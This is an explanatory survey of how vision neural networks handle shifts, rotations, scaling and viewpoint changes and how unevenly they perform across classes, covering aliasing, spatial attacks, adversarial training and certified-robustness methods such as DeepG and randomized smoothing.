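# Robustness of neural networks to rotation, scale and viewpoint, and evenness of performance across classes

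## Invariance, evenness across classes, and how both are measured

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. People use them to sort photographs, look for disease in medical scans and detect pedestrians from cars. Developers usually rate a network by the percentage of test images it gets right.

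That percentage leaves out two properties that matter in use. One is robustness to changes that shouldn't affect the network's answer, such as turning an object, shrinking it or photographing it from another side. The other is evenness across classes, where a class is a category such as "car" or "child". A network that does very well on the common classes can do poorly on a rare one with little effect on the average.

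### Classifiers, detectors and their data

An image classifier takes an image and returns one number for each class, but it doesn't return the object's location. The numbers add up to one, and people read them as probabilities. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) writes the probability that image x belongs to class j as P(y = j | x). A network with weights w estimates this probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest estimate.

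An object detector returns a list of entries, each with a box around part of the image, a class for the box's contents, and a confidence score. The list can have any length, including zero, so a detector can return nothing for a plainly visible object, which a classifier can't do.

The training set is the collection of labelled images that the training procedure uses to set the network's weights. The test set is a separate collection that developers hold back to check whether what the network has learned applies beyond its training examples. Researchers in this field very often use two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images (which researchers mostly use as a test set) in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten categories. Nominal accuracy is the share of correct answers on an ordinary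 test set that resembles the training data.

Training and test images reflect the same photographic habits. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, marked the position of the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all show a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can therefore reach a high nominal accuracy on terriers without having to recognise a small one near the edge of the frame.

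### Invariance and equivariance

Write f for the network, x for an image and T for a transformation of the image, such as a turn by ten degrees. The network is invariant to T if

f(T(x)) = f(x),

so that the output stays the same when the input changes. It is equivariant to T if

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where T′ is a known change of the output that matches T. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. As Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, put it, classification calls for invariance, while detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel) call for equivariance. If a pedestrian moves thirty pixels to the left, the detector's box should move thirty pixels to the left as well.

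Taken strictly, the equation f(T(x)) = f(x) requires all of the classifier's probabilities to stay the same. Most experiments check only whether the top class stays the same, which is much easier to satisfy.

A nuisance transformation leaves the correct label unchanged. Whether a transformation qualifies depends on the task and on the transformation's size. In digit recognition, for example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. Any claim of invariance therefore needs a stated range, such as "rotations of up to 30 degrees".

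Three kinds of change need to be distinguished. In-plane rotation turns the image like a photograph spun on a table. A change of scale makes the object larger or smaller in the frame. A change of three-dimensional viewpoint shows another side of the object, because either the camera has moved around it or the object has turned.

A computer can imitate in-plane rotation and scale by moving the pixels of a single photograph. For a rotation by the angle θ followed by a shift of (δu, δv), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, send the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

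u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

To change the scale, the program multiplies both coordinates by the same factor. These simulated transformations have two flaws. The new positions mostly fall between pixels, so the program has to blend neighbouring values, which softens the image slightly. A rotated rectangle also no longer fits its frame, so some of its corners are cut off and the program has to fill the empty corners of the frame, often with black. A careful experiment checks that the network isn't simply reacting to black corners.

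No rule of this kind can produce a new viewpoint. How far each point moves depends on its distance from the camera, which a photograph doesn't record, and surfaces come into view that the photograph doesn't show, such as the back of a bus photographed from the front. To test viewpoint, researchers need several photographs of the same object, a three-dimensional model to render, or a generative model to make up the missing surfaces, which is one reason there is less evidence on viewpoint than on rotation.

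### Why convolutional networks are only roughly shift-invariant

The simplest nuisance transformation is a sideways shift, and for decades people assumed that convolutional networks handled it by design. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often three pixels by three, across the image and records how well it matches at each position. Since the filter's weights are the same everywhere, a shifted pattern produces the same responses in shifted places, which makes the layer equivariant to shifts. If the network then adds up each filter's responses over the whole image, the total doesn't depend on the pattern's position, so it is invariant to shifts.

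Nothing comparable holds for rotation or scale. A filter that matches a vertical edge doesn't match a horizontal one, and a filter that fits a small wheel doesn't fit a wheel four times as wide. The network may learn other filters for those cases if the training set contains them, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. (Designers can build rotation symmetry into a network, a remedy that comes up again with three-dimensional scans.)

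Even for shifts the argument has a gap, because practical networks also downsample. At several points they keep only every second value in each direction, which saves computation and lets later filters take in a larger part of the image. A common way of doing this is max-pooling, which replaces each small window of values by its maximum. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example small enough to do by hand. Take the signal

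0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

and apply max-pooling with windows two wide, moving two places at a time. The windows are (0,0), (1,1), (0,0), (1,1), and the result is 0, 1, 0, 1. Now shift the signal one place to the left, with the value that falls off the end reappearing at the other side:

0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

The windows are now (0,1), (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The input pattern has only moved by one place, but the output no longer shows it. Shifting the original input by two places instead preserves the pattern, giving 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the first result shifted by one place.

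This effect is called aliasing. The sampling theorem of signal processing requires at least two samples per cycle of the finest detail in a signal. With fewer, fine detail turns into false coarse detail, as when a wheel in a film seems to spin backwards. Each downsampling step in a network doubles the spacing between the shifts for which exact invariance can be expected. Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor for InceptionResNetV2, a strong classifier of the time, at 60, so exact invariance could be expected for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

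### What the one-pixel experiments found

Azulay and Weiss made pairs of images from 1,000 random ImageNet images. The two images in each pair differed by one pixel in position or size, which people can't see. They then counted how often a network's top answer changed between the two, and the rate depended heavily on how they prepared the images. For three networks from the PyTorch software library, shifting an ordinary crop by one pixel changed the answer for 6 to 7% of images. When they shrank the image and placed it on a black background before shifting it, the answer changed for 18 to 20%. The worst combinations of network and preparation came close to 30%.

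All these networks had been trained with data augmentation, which uses transformed copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged. These copies included random shifts. Azulay and Weiss attribute the failure to photographers' habits. Sensitivity was near zero for test images that closely resembled training images and approached 30% for unusual ones. The networks had learned to ignore shifts in familiar-looking images, but not shifts in general. Something similar seems to hold for today's vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that they fail on rotated versions of the same image across datasets and model sizes, doing best on real photographs and worst on symbolic sketches.

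Zhang used the textbook remedy of blurring before subsampling. Max-pooling first takes the maximum at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output equally. It then discards every second value, which breaks this property. Zhang put a small blur between the two steps. In the worked example, the maximum at every position is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Averaging each value with its neighbours in the proportions 1:2:1 and then keeping every second value gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The two outputs now differ by at most 0.25 at any position, compared with at most 1 without the blur. Their totals were 2 and 4 without the blur but are now both 3, so a network that sums responses over the image gets the same result for both signals.

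On ImageNet, blurring brought a modest gain. With ResNet-50, a standard network of 50 layers, two randomly shifted copies of an image received the same label 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which was surprising because blurring discards information. When Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks on shrunken pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers. They attribute the remaining changes to the thresholds that networks apply between layers. In their example, blurring and subsampling a single spike gives 0, 4, 4, 0 when the spike is in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 when it is in the next. Both outputs add up to 8, but a threshold that passes on only values above 5 changes the totals to 0 and 6.

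Later designs closed more of the gap, though mostly for an artificial kind of shift. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, designed a network that keeps whichever set of alternate values has the most energy, so that the choice moves with the image. Singh and colleagues reach 100% consistency on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 with a different sampling rule. These guarantees concern circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. A real camera that turns slightly loses a strip of the scene and gains a new one. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested realistic shifts. For about 7% of images, some one-pixel shift changed the label given by DINOv2, a large vision model from Meta. The model's internal description of the image was less stable. For about 38% of images, some one-pixel shift changed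 which other picture the model rated as most similar. This matters because many applications use the description instead of the label.

Many newer networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and compare the patches with one another. This is a coarse kind of sampling, because a small shift can move the edge of an object from one patch into the next. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran a fixed network on four offset grids and averaged the results. On street scenes, this raised the score for labelling pixels from 52.9 to 53.5 out of 100 but took four times as long to run.

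### Random-case and worst-case accuracy

A test that allows a range of transformations can be scored in two natural ways. Random-case accuracy is the share of correct answers when each image undergoes a transformation drawn at random from the range. This is the average of [f(T(x)) = y] over images x and transformations T, where f is the network, y is the true label, and the bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it doesn't. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every transformation in the range. This takes the bracket's minimum over transformations for each image, then averages over images. If the range contains 169 shifts and the network gets an image wrong under only one of them, the image contributes 168/169 to the random-case score and nothing to the worst-case score.

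In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) measured worst-case accuracy over circular shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. XCiT-Small, a mid-sized transformer, had a nominal accuracy of 82.0% and a worst-case accuracy of 70.9%. After they rebuilt it so that almost every step avoids aliasing, the figures were 81.8% and 81.3%. The rebuilt model took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original.

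Consistency is a related measure of whether the answer stays the same, regardless of the true label. It can reveal instability that accuracy does not show. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B on multiple-choice questions about images, then shifted the images. Of about 28,000 shifted images, 694 changed a right answer to a wrong one and 618 changed a wrong answer to a right one. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.3 percentage points, although 6.2% of the answers changed.

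The same experiment shows how much the worst case depends on the number of attempts. While 6.2% of individual shifts changed the answer, 16.8% of images had at least one shift that did. For rotation, the figures were 12.2% and 16.6%. Each image got eight shifts but only two rotations, so the similar totals don't mean the model is equally sensitive to both. If failures were spread randomly across images, eight shifts at 6.2% each would affect about 40% of images. The actual figure was 16.8%, so the failures are concentrated in a minority of images. Larger models in the same family were no more stable. Across all the kinds of change that Wani and colleagues tried, 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer with the 2-billion-parameter model and 47.6% with the more accurate 4-billion-parameter model.

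Random-case accuracy estimates how often the network will err if conditions in use vary as they do in the test. Worst-case accuracy is the better guide if someone is deliberately searching for an angle that makes the network fail, or if a camera will see the same object in hundreds of slightly different positions and one error is enough to do harm.

### Accuracy by class

Per-class accuracy is accuracy computed separately on the examples of each class, and worst-class accuracy is the lowest of these figures. Suppose a classifier for street scenes gives the following results on a test set of 1,000 images.

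| Class | Images | Correct | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Adults | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Children | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 969 | 96.9% |

The overall accuracy of 96.9% mostly reflects accuracy on cars. The unweighted mean of the three classes, (98 + 95 + 75) / 3, is 89.3%, and the worst-class accuracy is 75%. If the classifier misclassified every child, its overall accuracy would still be 93.9%. Children are a critical class here, meaning that misrecognizing them can cause serious harm, and neither average takes account of that. The unweighted mean corrects for class size but otherwise treats an error on a child as no worse than an error on a car.

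Worst-class accuracy is noisy when classes are small. The 75% for children is based on only 40 images, so its margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way, compared with about one point for cars. When there are many classes, the lowest accuracy is also partly due to chance. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images for each of its thousand classes, so some classes will look worse than they are.

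For detectors, the corresponding figure is the miss rate, the share of real objects that the detector fails to find. Evaluators compare the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by people, and usually accept a match if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. A detector that finds 30 of 40 children has a miss rate of 25% for children. Researchers have measured a gap between adults and children in real pedestrian detectors. A miss rate means little on its own, because accepting boxes with lower confidence scores can reduce it, but this produces more false alarms. A fair comparison between two detectors, or between adults and children, keeps the confidence threshold or the rate of false alarms fixed.

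### Failures that both averages hide

Robustness and evenness can also fail together, in one class at one angle. The accuracies below are invented, and each cell has the same number of images.

| | Front | Side | Rear | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 85% | 86% | 99% | 90% |
| Adults | 86% | 85% | 99% | 90% |
| Cyclists | 99% | 99% | 72% | 90% |
| Mean | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

This network gets more than a quarter of cyclists wrong when it sees them from behind, as a car about to overtake would. Yet its accuracy is perfectly even when averaged by class or by viewing angle, because good results from the front and side raise the average for cyclists, and good results for cars and adults raise the average for rear views.

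Averages can hide worse failures in a larger table. If a class has n equally common angles and a mean accuracy of m percent, accuracy in a single cell can be as low as 100 − n(100 − m) percent, or zero if that is negative. With three angles and a mean of 90%, the lowest possible accuracy is 70%. With ten angles it is zero, so a network could fail on every image of one class from one direction while each class and each direction still averaged 90%.

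Finding such a cell requires a test set with enough images of every combination of class and angle. Ten classes at ten angles make 100 cells, so 40 images per cell requires 4,000 images, each with its angle recorded. Even then, the estimate for each cell would be no more precise than the one for children above.

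## Small rotations and shifts of photographs, with attacks, remedies and proofs

Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes some of a network's answers. Larger shifts and small rotations change many more, especially if an attacker can choose among them. Engstrom and colleagues measured these effects on three classifiers that were standard in 2017. One was a small convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and the other two were residual networks, a common convolutional design, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

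They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width in each direction, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet images 299 pixels wide. They moved the pixels with the rotation-and-shift formula given earlier and filled the empty parts of the frame with black. A person can easily recognise a car in a picture altered this much.

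### Three ways to search for a bad setting

The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv, and tries to solve

maximise L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y) over δu, δv and θ.

Here T is the transformation, x is the image and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and the attacker adjusts the angle and shifts to raise it.

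Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches. The gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 settings in all. The worst-of-k search draws k settings at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Only the gradient search needs access to the network's weights. For the other two, an attacker only has to submit images and read the outputs.

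| Accuracy of the standard networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The grid search lowered accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Much of the drop on MNIST comes from combining rotations with shifts, since accuracy was still 71% with rotations alone and 90% with shifts alone.

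To rule out cropping as the cause, Engstrom and colleagues added black borders to the images so that rotations and shifts cut nothing off, and trained new networks on the padded images. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

The gradient search did so badly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that 200 steps were about as harmful as a single random draw. This is because of the shape of the loss, which can be drawn as a map with the shift on one axis, the angle on the other, and the loss as height. A gradient search climbs the nearest hill and stops at the top. When Engstrom and colleagues drew such maps for individual images, they found many low hills scattered around the few high ones. On MNIST there were also large flat areas, where the search has no slope to follow. The angles that fool a network therefore fall in separate ranges, so a picture can be misclassified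 at 8 degrees, classified correctly at 15 and misclassified again at 21.

Earlier research had found that gradient searches reliably come close to the worst case when the attacker may instead change every pixel value by a small amount. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that poor local maxima are harder to escape with rotations and shifts because there are so few numbers to adjust. Having so few numbers also makes an exhaustive grid search feasible, but it would be impractical for thousands of separate pixel values.

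Testing the CIFAR-10 network with the gradient search alone would give a worst-case accuracy of 63%, when the real figure is below 3%. Even the grid result is only an upper limit, because the angles on the grid are two degrees apart and an image may fail at an angle in between.

### Augmentation, training on the worst of ten, and voting

The obvious remedy is data augmentation, which applies a random rotation and shift from the allowed range to each image at every training step. This raised accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, while nominal accuracy dropped by ten points to 66.0%. Training on a wider range, with rotations of up to 40 degrees, brought accuracy under the grid search to 33.9%.

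One plausible explanation is that a random setting is usually an easy one. If an image fails at only a few of the 775 settings, as most of them did, augmentation will rarely show the network the settings it gets wrong. Engstrom and colleagues therefore made the training harder:

1. For each training image, draw ten random settings from the allowed range.
2. Run the current network on all ten transformed copies.
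3. Keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that copy.

This is a form of adversarial training, or training on inputs altered, within set limits, to make the current network err. For each image, ordinary training runs the network forward once, then backward once to work out the adjustments. Worst-of-10 training needs ten forward runs and one backward run, so it takes about six times as much computation. A full grid search at each step would have found harder copies but multiplied the training time by several hundred.

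Worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 76.1%, practically the same as the standard network's, whereas augmentation had lowered it.

The other remedy, which doesn't change the network's weights, is to make several copies of each image, randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and return the label that the network gives most often. An attacker who has found one angle that fools the network now needs most of the nearby angles to fool it too. On ImageNet, this voting raised the standard network's grid accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2%. But voting can lower accuracy if the network has never learned to handle rotated images. The standard CIFAR-10 network lost 12 points of nominal accuracy with voting, and the standard MNIST network's grid accuracy fell from 26.0% to 18.8%.

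The best ImageNet result, 56%, came from combining worst-of-10 training with voting. The usual comparison is with the 34% that augmentation reached without voting, but this credits the new training method with some of what voting did:

| ImageNet accuracy under grid search | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Augmentation up to 40 degrees | 33.9% | 47.0% |
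| Worst-of-10 training up to 30 degrees | 52.8% | 56.5% |

When both methods use voting, worst-of-10 training is ahead of augmentation by about 10 points instead of 19. The best combination gets 75% of unaltered images right, but its accuracy falls by more than 18 points at the worst setting on the grid.

Some of the robustness also depended on the black corners. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated images with black filling had a grid accuracy of 59.9% when the attack used black filling too, but 40.6% when the attack filled the gaps by mirroring the picture at its edge. Training on a random mix of the two fillings gave 57.0% against black filling and 52.6% against mirroring.

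Changing the architecture has helped more with shifts than with rotations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) tested a network that averages its responses over the whole image before classifying it. This made the network much more robust to shifts, but not significantly more robust to rotation or scaling. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) proposes layers that are equivariant to rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Their mathematical guarantee holds at those angles, which are all outside Engstrom and colleagues' 30-degree limit.

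### Does robustness to pixel noise rule out robustness to rotation?

Most research on adversarial training has studied pixel noise, in which the attacker may change each pixel's value by up to a small amount ε. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on networks trained against such noise. On CIFAR-10 the noise-trained network scored 6.0%, slightly better than the standard network's 2.8%. On MNIST it scored 1.2%, far worse than the standard network's 26.0%.

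Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the conflict is nearly unavoidable for one artificial problem. Each "image" in this problem is a square grid of numbers with a label y, which is either +1 or −1. The number at one fixed position is a strong clue to the label, equal to y plus random noise with standard deviation 1/α. The other d numbers are weak clues, each equal to ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

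If α = 2 and d = 10,000, the strong clue is ±1 with noise of 0.5, and each weak clue is ±0.02 with noise of 1. A classifier can use the sign of the strong clue, which is right 97.7% of the time. It can also add up all the weak clues. Their total is ±200 with noise of 100, so its sign is also right 97.7% of the time.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 2η (0.04) can turn each weak clue's average from 0.02 to −0.02. The total then changes sign, and the classifier that relies on it is right only 2.3% of the time. The strong clue shrinks from 1 to 0.96, which hardly matters. A classifier that has to withstand pixel noise must therefore rely on the strong clue.

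A spatial attacker, by contrast, can disrupt the strong clue but not the weak ones. The weak clues are interchangeable, so moving them around changes nothing. If the strong clue moves, a classifier that reads only its usual place gets a weak clue instead and is right about 51% of the time. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the strong clue can be in any of 49 places. Searching for it doesn't help much, since a value of about 1 doesn't stand out among 48 others with noise of 1. Adding up all 49 values gives a signal of about 2 against noise of about 7. The safe choice against shifts is to ignore those 49 places and add up the remaining weak clues, but pixel noise defeats that method.

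Tramèr and Boneh's theorem covers every possible classifier for this problem, not just these two. It takes the average of the error rate under pixel noise and the error rate under spatial moves, and shows that

average error ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N),

where N is the number of places to which the attacker can move the strong clue. The last term shrinks towards zero as N grows. A classifier that always answers +1 has an average error of 1/2, so with many possible places no classifier can do much better than that.

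The argument assumes that all the noise-resistant evidence is in a single number, which looks like its neighbours once it has moved. This is rarely true of photographs. The outline of a wheel, for example, covers hundreds of pixels that move together, and a convolutional filter can detect it in any position. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their artificial data are much simpler than real images.

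Their experiments on real networks found a much milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against pixel noise kept 71.0% accuracy under noise but about 9% under rotations and shifts. A network trained only against rotations and shifts kept about 83% under those and 0% under noise. They then trained a third network on whichever attack was worse for each image, and it classified 65.7% of images correctly under both attacks. Without any conflict, the best possible result would have been 71.0%. On MNIST the corresponding figures were 83.8% and 91.4%. A single network could therefore resist both attacks, with accuracy five to eight points below the no-conflict limit.

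Robustness to each attack separately doesn't guarantee robustness to a smaller rotation or shift combined with weaker noise. This combination reduced the third network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.7% to 56.0%, and its MNIST counterpart's from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found that the conflict depends on the kind of spatial change. They trained networks against increasingly strong pixel noise, then attacked them either by rotating, shifting and scaling the whole image or by warping it locally, which moves neighbouring pixels by slightly different amounts. As robustness to noise increased, robustness to whole-image moves tended to fall, but robustness to local warping rose. The scores below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over attacks of several strengths.

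| Training | Pixel noise | Local warping | Whole-image moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| Against pixel noise | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Against all three, equally weighted | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |

The network trained against all three attacks did better than the ordinary network on each, which is evidence that the toy model doesn't describe photographs well. Sun and colleagues suggest that noise-trained networks rely on a few pixels along an object's outline, while rotation-trained networks use many more pixels. The scores for whole-image moves are probably too high, because Sun and colleagues searched for the worst move with gradient steps, a method that did badly in Engstrom and colleagues' comparison.

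### Proving that no angle in a range changes the answer

A grid search can't rule out a failure between two tested angles, however fine the grid. Certified robustness can, because it is a mathematical guarantee that no transformation within a stated range changes the network's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best available attack.

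*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepG, a system that bounds pixel values. As an image rotates, the value at any fixed position traces a curve, because different parts of the original pass through that position. DeepG divides the range of angles into intervals and encloses the curve in each interval between two straight lines.

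Their worked example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit over rotations φ from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0 to 0.785 radians. DeepG starts by sampling five angles, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, at which the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. It then computes the straight line that stays below all five points while lying as close to them as possible. The result is

1.07 − 0.9φ.

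This line may still cross the curve between the samples. DeepG therefore calculates a limit on how steeply the curve can rise or fall, and uses it to bound how far the line could lie above the curve at any angle. Here the bound is 0.08, plus a tolerance of 0.02 for the calculation itself. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives

0.97 − 0.9φ,

which is below the curve at every angle in the interval. The upper line comes from the same procedure in reverse.

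Once every pixel has its two lines, a second program, the verifier, calculates layer by layer how high or low each class's score could be for any image whose pixels lie between their lines. If the correct class scores highest in every case, the proof is complete. Earlier methods gave each pixel one minimum and one maximum for the whole interval, which allowed many more impossible images. The lines are tighter because they all depend on the same angle.

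They still include some images that no rotation would produce. A proof can therefore fail because of one of these impossible images, even if the network classifies every real rotation correctly. Dividing the range of rotations into shorter intervals reduces the problem. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, ran DeepG on MNIST for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. It certified 86% of images with six-degree intervals. With one-degree intervals it certified 98%, which was every image the network had classified correctly.

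DeepG's main drawback was that it was slow. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, it took about 40 minutes per image to certify 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Their version, Super-DeepG, certified the same share in 7.6 seconds per image. The best line under a set of points must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could move closer. Super-DeepG can therefore try each point in turn with a simple formula and handle all pixels at once on a graphics processor. Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG can only run on an ordinary processor.

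### Proofs from voting

Voting over random copies can also support a proof. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) introduced transformation-specific smoothing, which replaces the network with a smoothed classifier. This classifier averages the network's probabilities over many randomly altered copies of the image and picks the class with the highest average.

Shifts are the simplest case. Suppose the random shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an attacker first moves the image by five pixels. Shifting by five pixels and then by a random amount is the same as shifting once by the random amount plus five. The attacker has only moved the bell curve sideways. If the curve is wide, the old and new curves mostly overlap, and a class with a large lead can't lose it. With bell-curve smoothing, the answer is safe for every change smaller than

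R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is a lower limit on the leading class's average probability, p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, R is about 1.28σ, so random shifts with a standard deviation of ten pixels protect against any shift of up to about 12.8 pixels. The argument works only if the program fills the gaps by reflecting the image, because with black filling, two shifts in a row would no longer be equivalent to a single shift.

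Rotations break this argument even with careful filling. Every rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so turning an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 30 degrees once. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, had identified this interpolation error as the main obstacle and proposed ways of bounding it. Li and colleagues get round it by using random pixel noise for the smoothing instead of random rotations. To certify a range of angles, they

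1. rotate the image to N evenly spaced angles in the range;
2. compute for each rotated image the radius R within which no change of pixel values alters the smoothed answer;
3. compute an upper limit M on how far the image at any angle in the range can be from the nearest of the N rotated images;
4. accept the proof if the answer is correct at all N angles and M is smaller than every R.

The distances in steps 2 and 3 are the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. Calculating M requires much finer sampling and a limit on how fast the image can change between samples, but it doesn't involve the network. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles with 200 finer samples in each gap, so they had to evaluate the smoothed classifier at only those 556 angles instead of more than 100,000. Scaling works the same way.

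DeepG's proof is deterministic and applies to the unmodified network. TSS instead certifies a smoothed classifier, which needs thousands of network runs for each image. It estimates the probabilities from random samples, so each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error.

The table gives certified accuracies for both approaches. The DeepG figures come from Li and colleagues' comparison and the Super-DeepG figures from Cohen and colleagues. The networks differ, and Cohen and colleagues used only 100 test images per dataset, so small differences in accuracy mean little. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide.

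| Dataset | Range | Bounding pixel values | Smoothing (TSS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 98% (Super-DeepG) | – |
| MNIST | Rotation ±50° | – | 97.4% |
| MNIST | Scaling ±30% | 85.0% (DeepG) | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 65% (Super-DeepG) | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±30° | 10.6% (DeepG) | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling ±30% | 0% (DeepG) | 58.8% |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation ±5° | 18% (Super-DeepG) | – |
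| ImageNet | Rotation ±30° | – | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | Scaling ±30% | – | 26.4% |

Smoothing copes better with wide ranges and large images. Li and colleagues also attacked their smoothed classifier and an ordinary network. On ImageNet, under rotations of up to 30 degrees, the smoothed classifier kept 37.8% accuracy and the ordinary network 37.0%. Under scaling, the ordinary network did clearly better, with 49.8% against 36.4%. Only the smoothed classifier has a proven minimum accuracy, but it wasn't harder to fool in these ImageNet tests. On CIFAR-10, however, it kept 69.4% accuracy under rotations of up to 30 degrees, while the ordinary network kept 21.4%.

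*GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to more changes, such as pixelation and other kinds of blur. It did about as well as TSS on simple changes like shifts, but the newly covered changes were harder to certify.

### Certificates for a moving camera

All these proofs concern rotating, shifting or resizing a flat image. When a camera moves, perspective changes too, and the new view depends on distances to objects in the scene, which a photograph doesn't record. Earlier smoothing methods for camera motion therefore needed a three-dimensional scan of the scene.

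For a flat object, such as a traffic sign or a runway, the camera's position relative to the surface is enough. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use this to extend the pixel-bounding approach to camera motion. A point at (u₀, v₀) in the first view appears in the second at

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃),

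with a similar formula for v. The nine numbers H follow from the camera's movement and the position of the surface. For an ordinary rotation or shift the denominator is 1. For a change of perspective it varies across the image, which makes the nearer edge of a sign look larger than the far edge. If the camera turns on the spot without changing place, the formula holds for any scene, flat or not.

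Durand and colleagues certified networks from an annual competition for verification software, using 100 images per dataset. The table gives the share of images certified for camera rotations from 0 to 5 degrees. Roll spins the picture within its frame, pitch tilts the camera up or down, and yaw turns it left or right.

| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
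| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |

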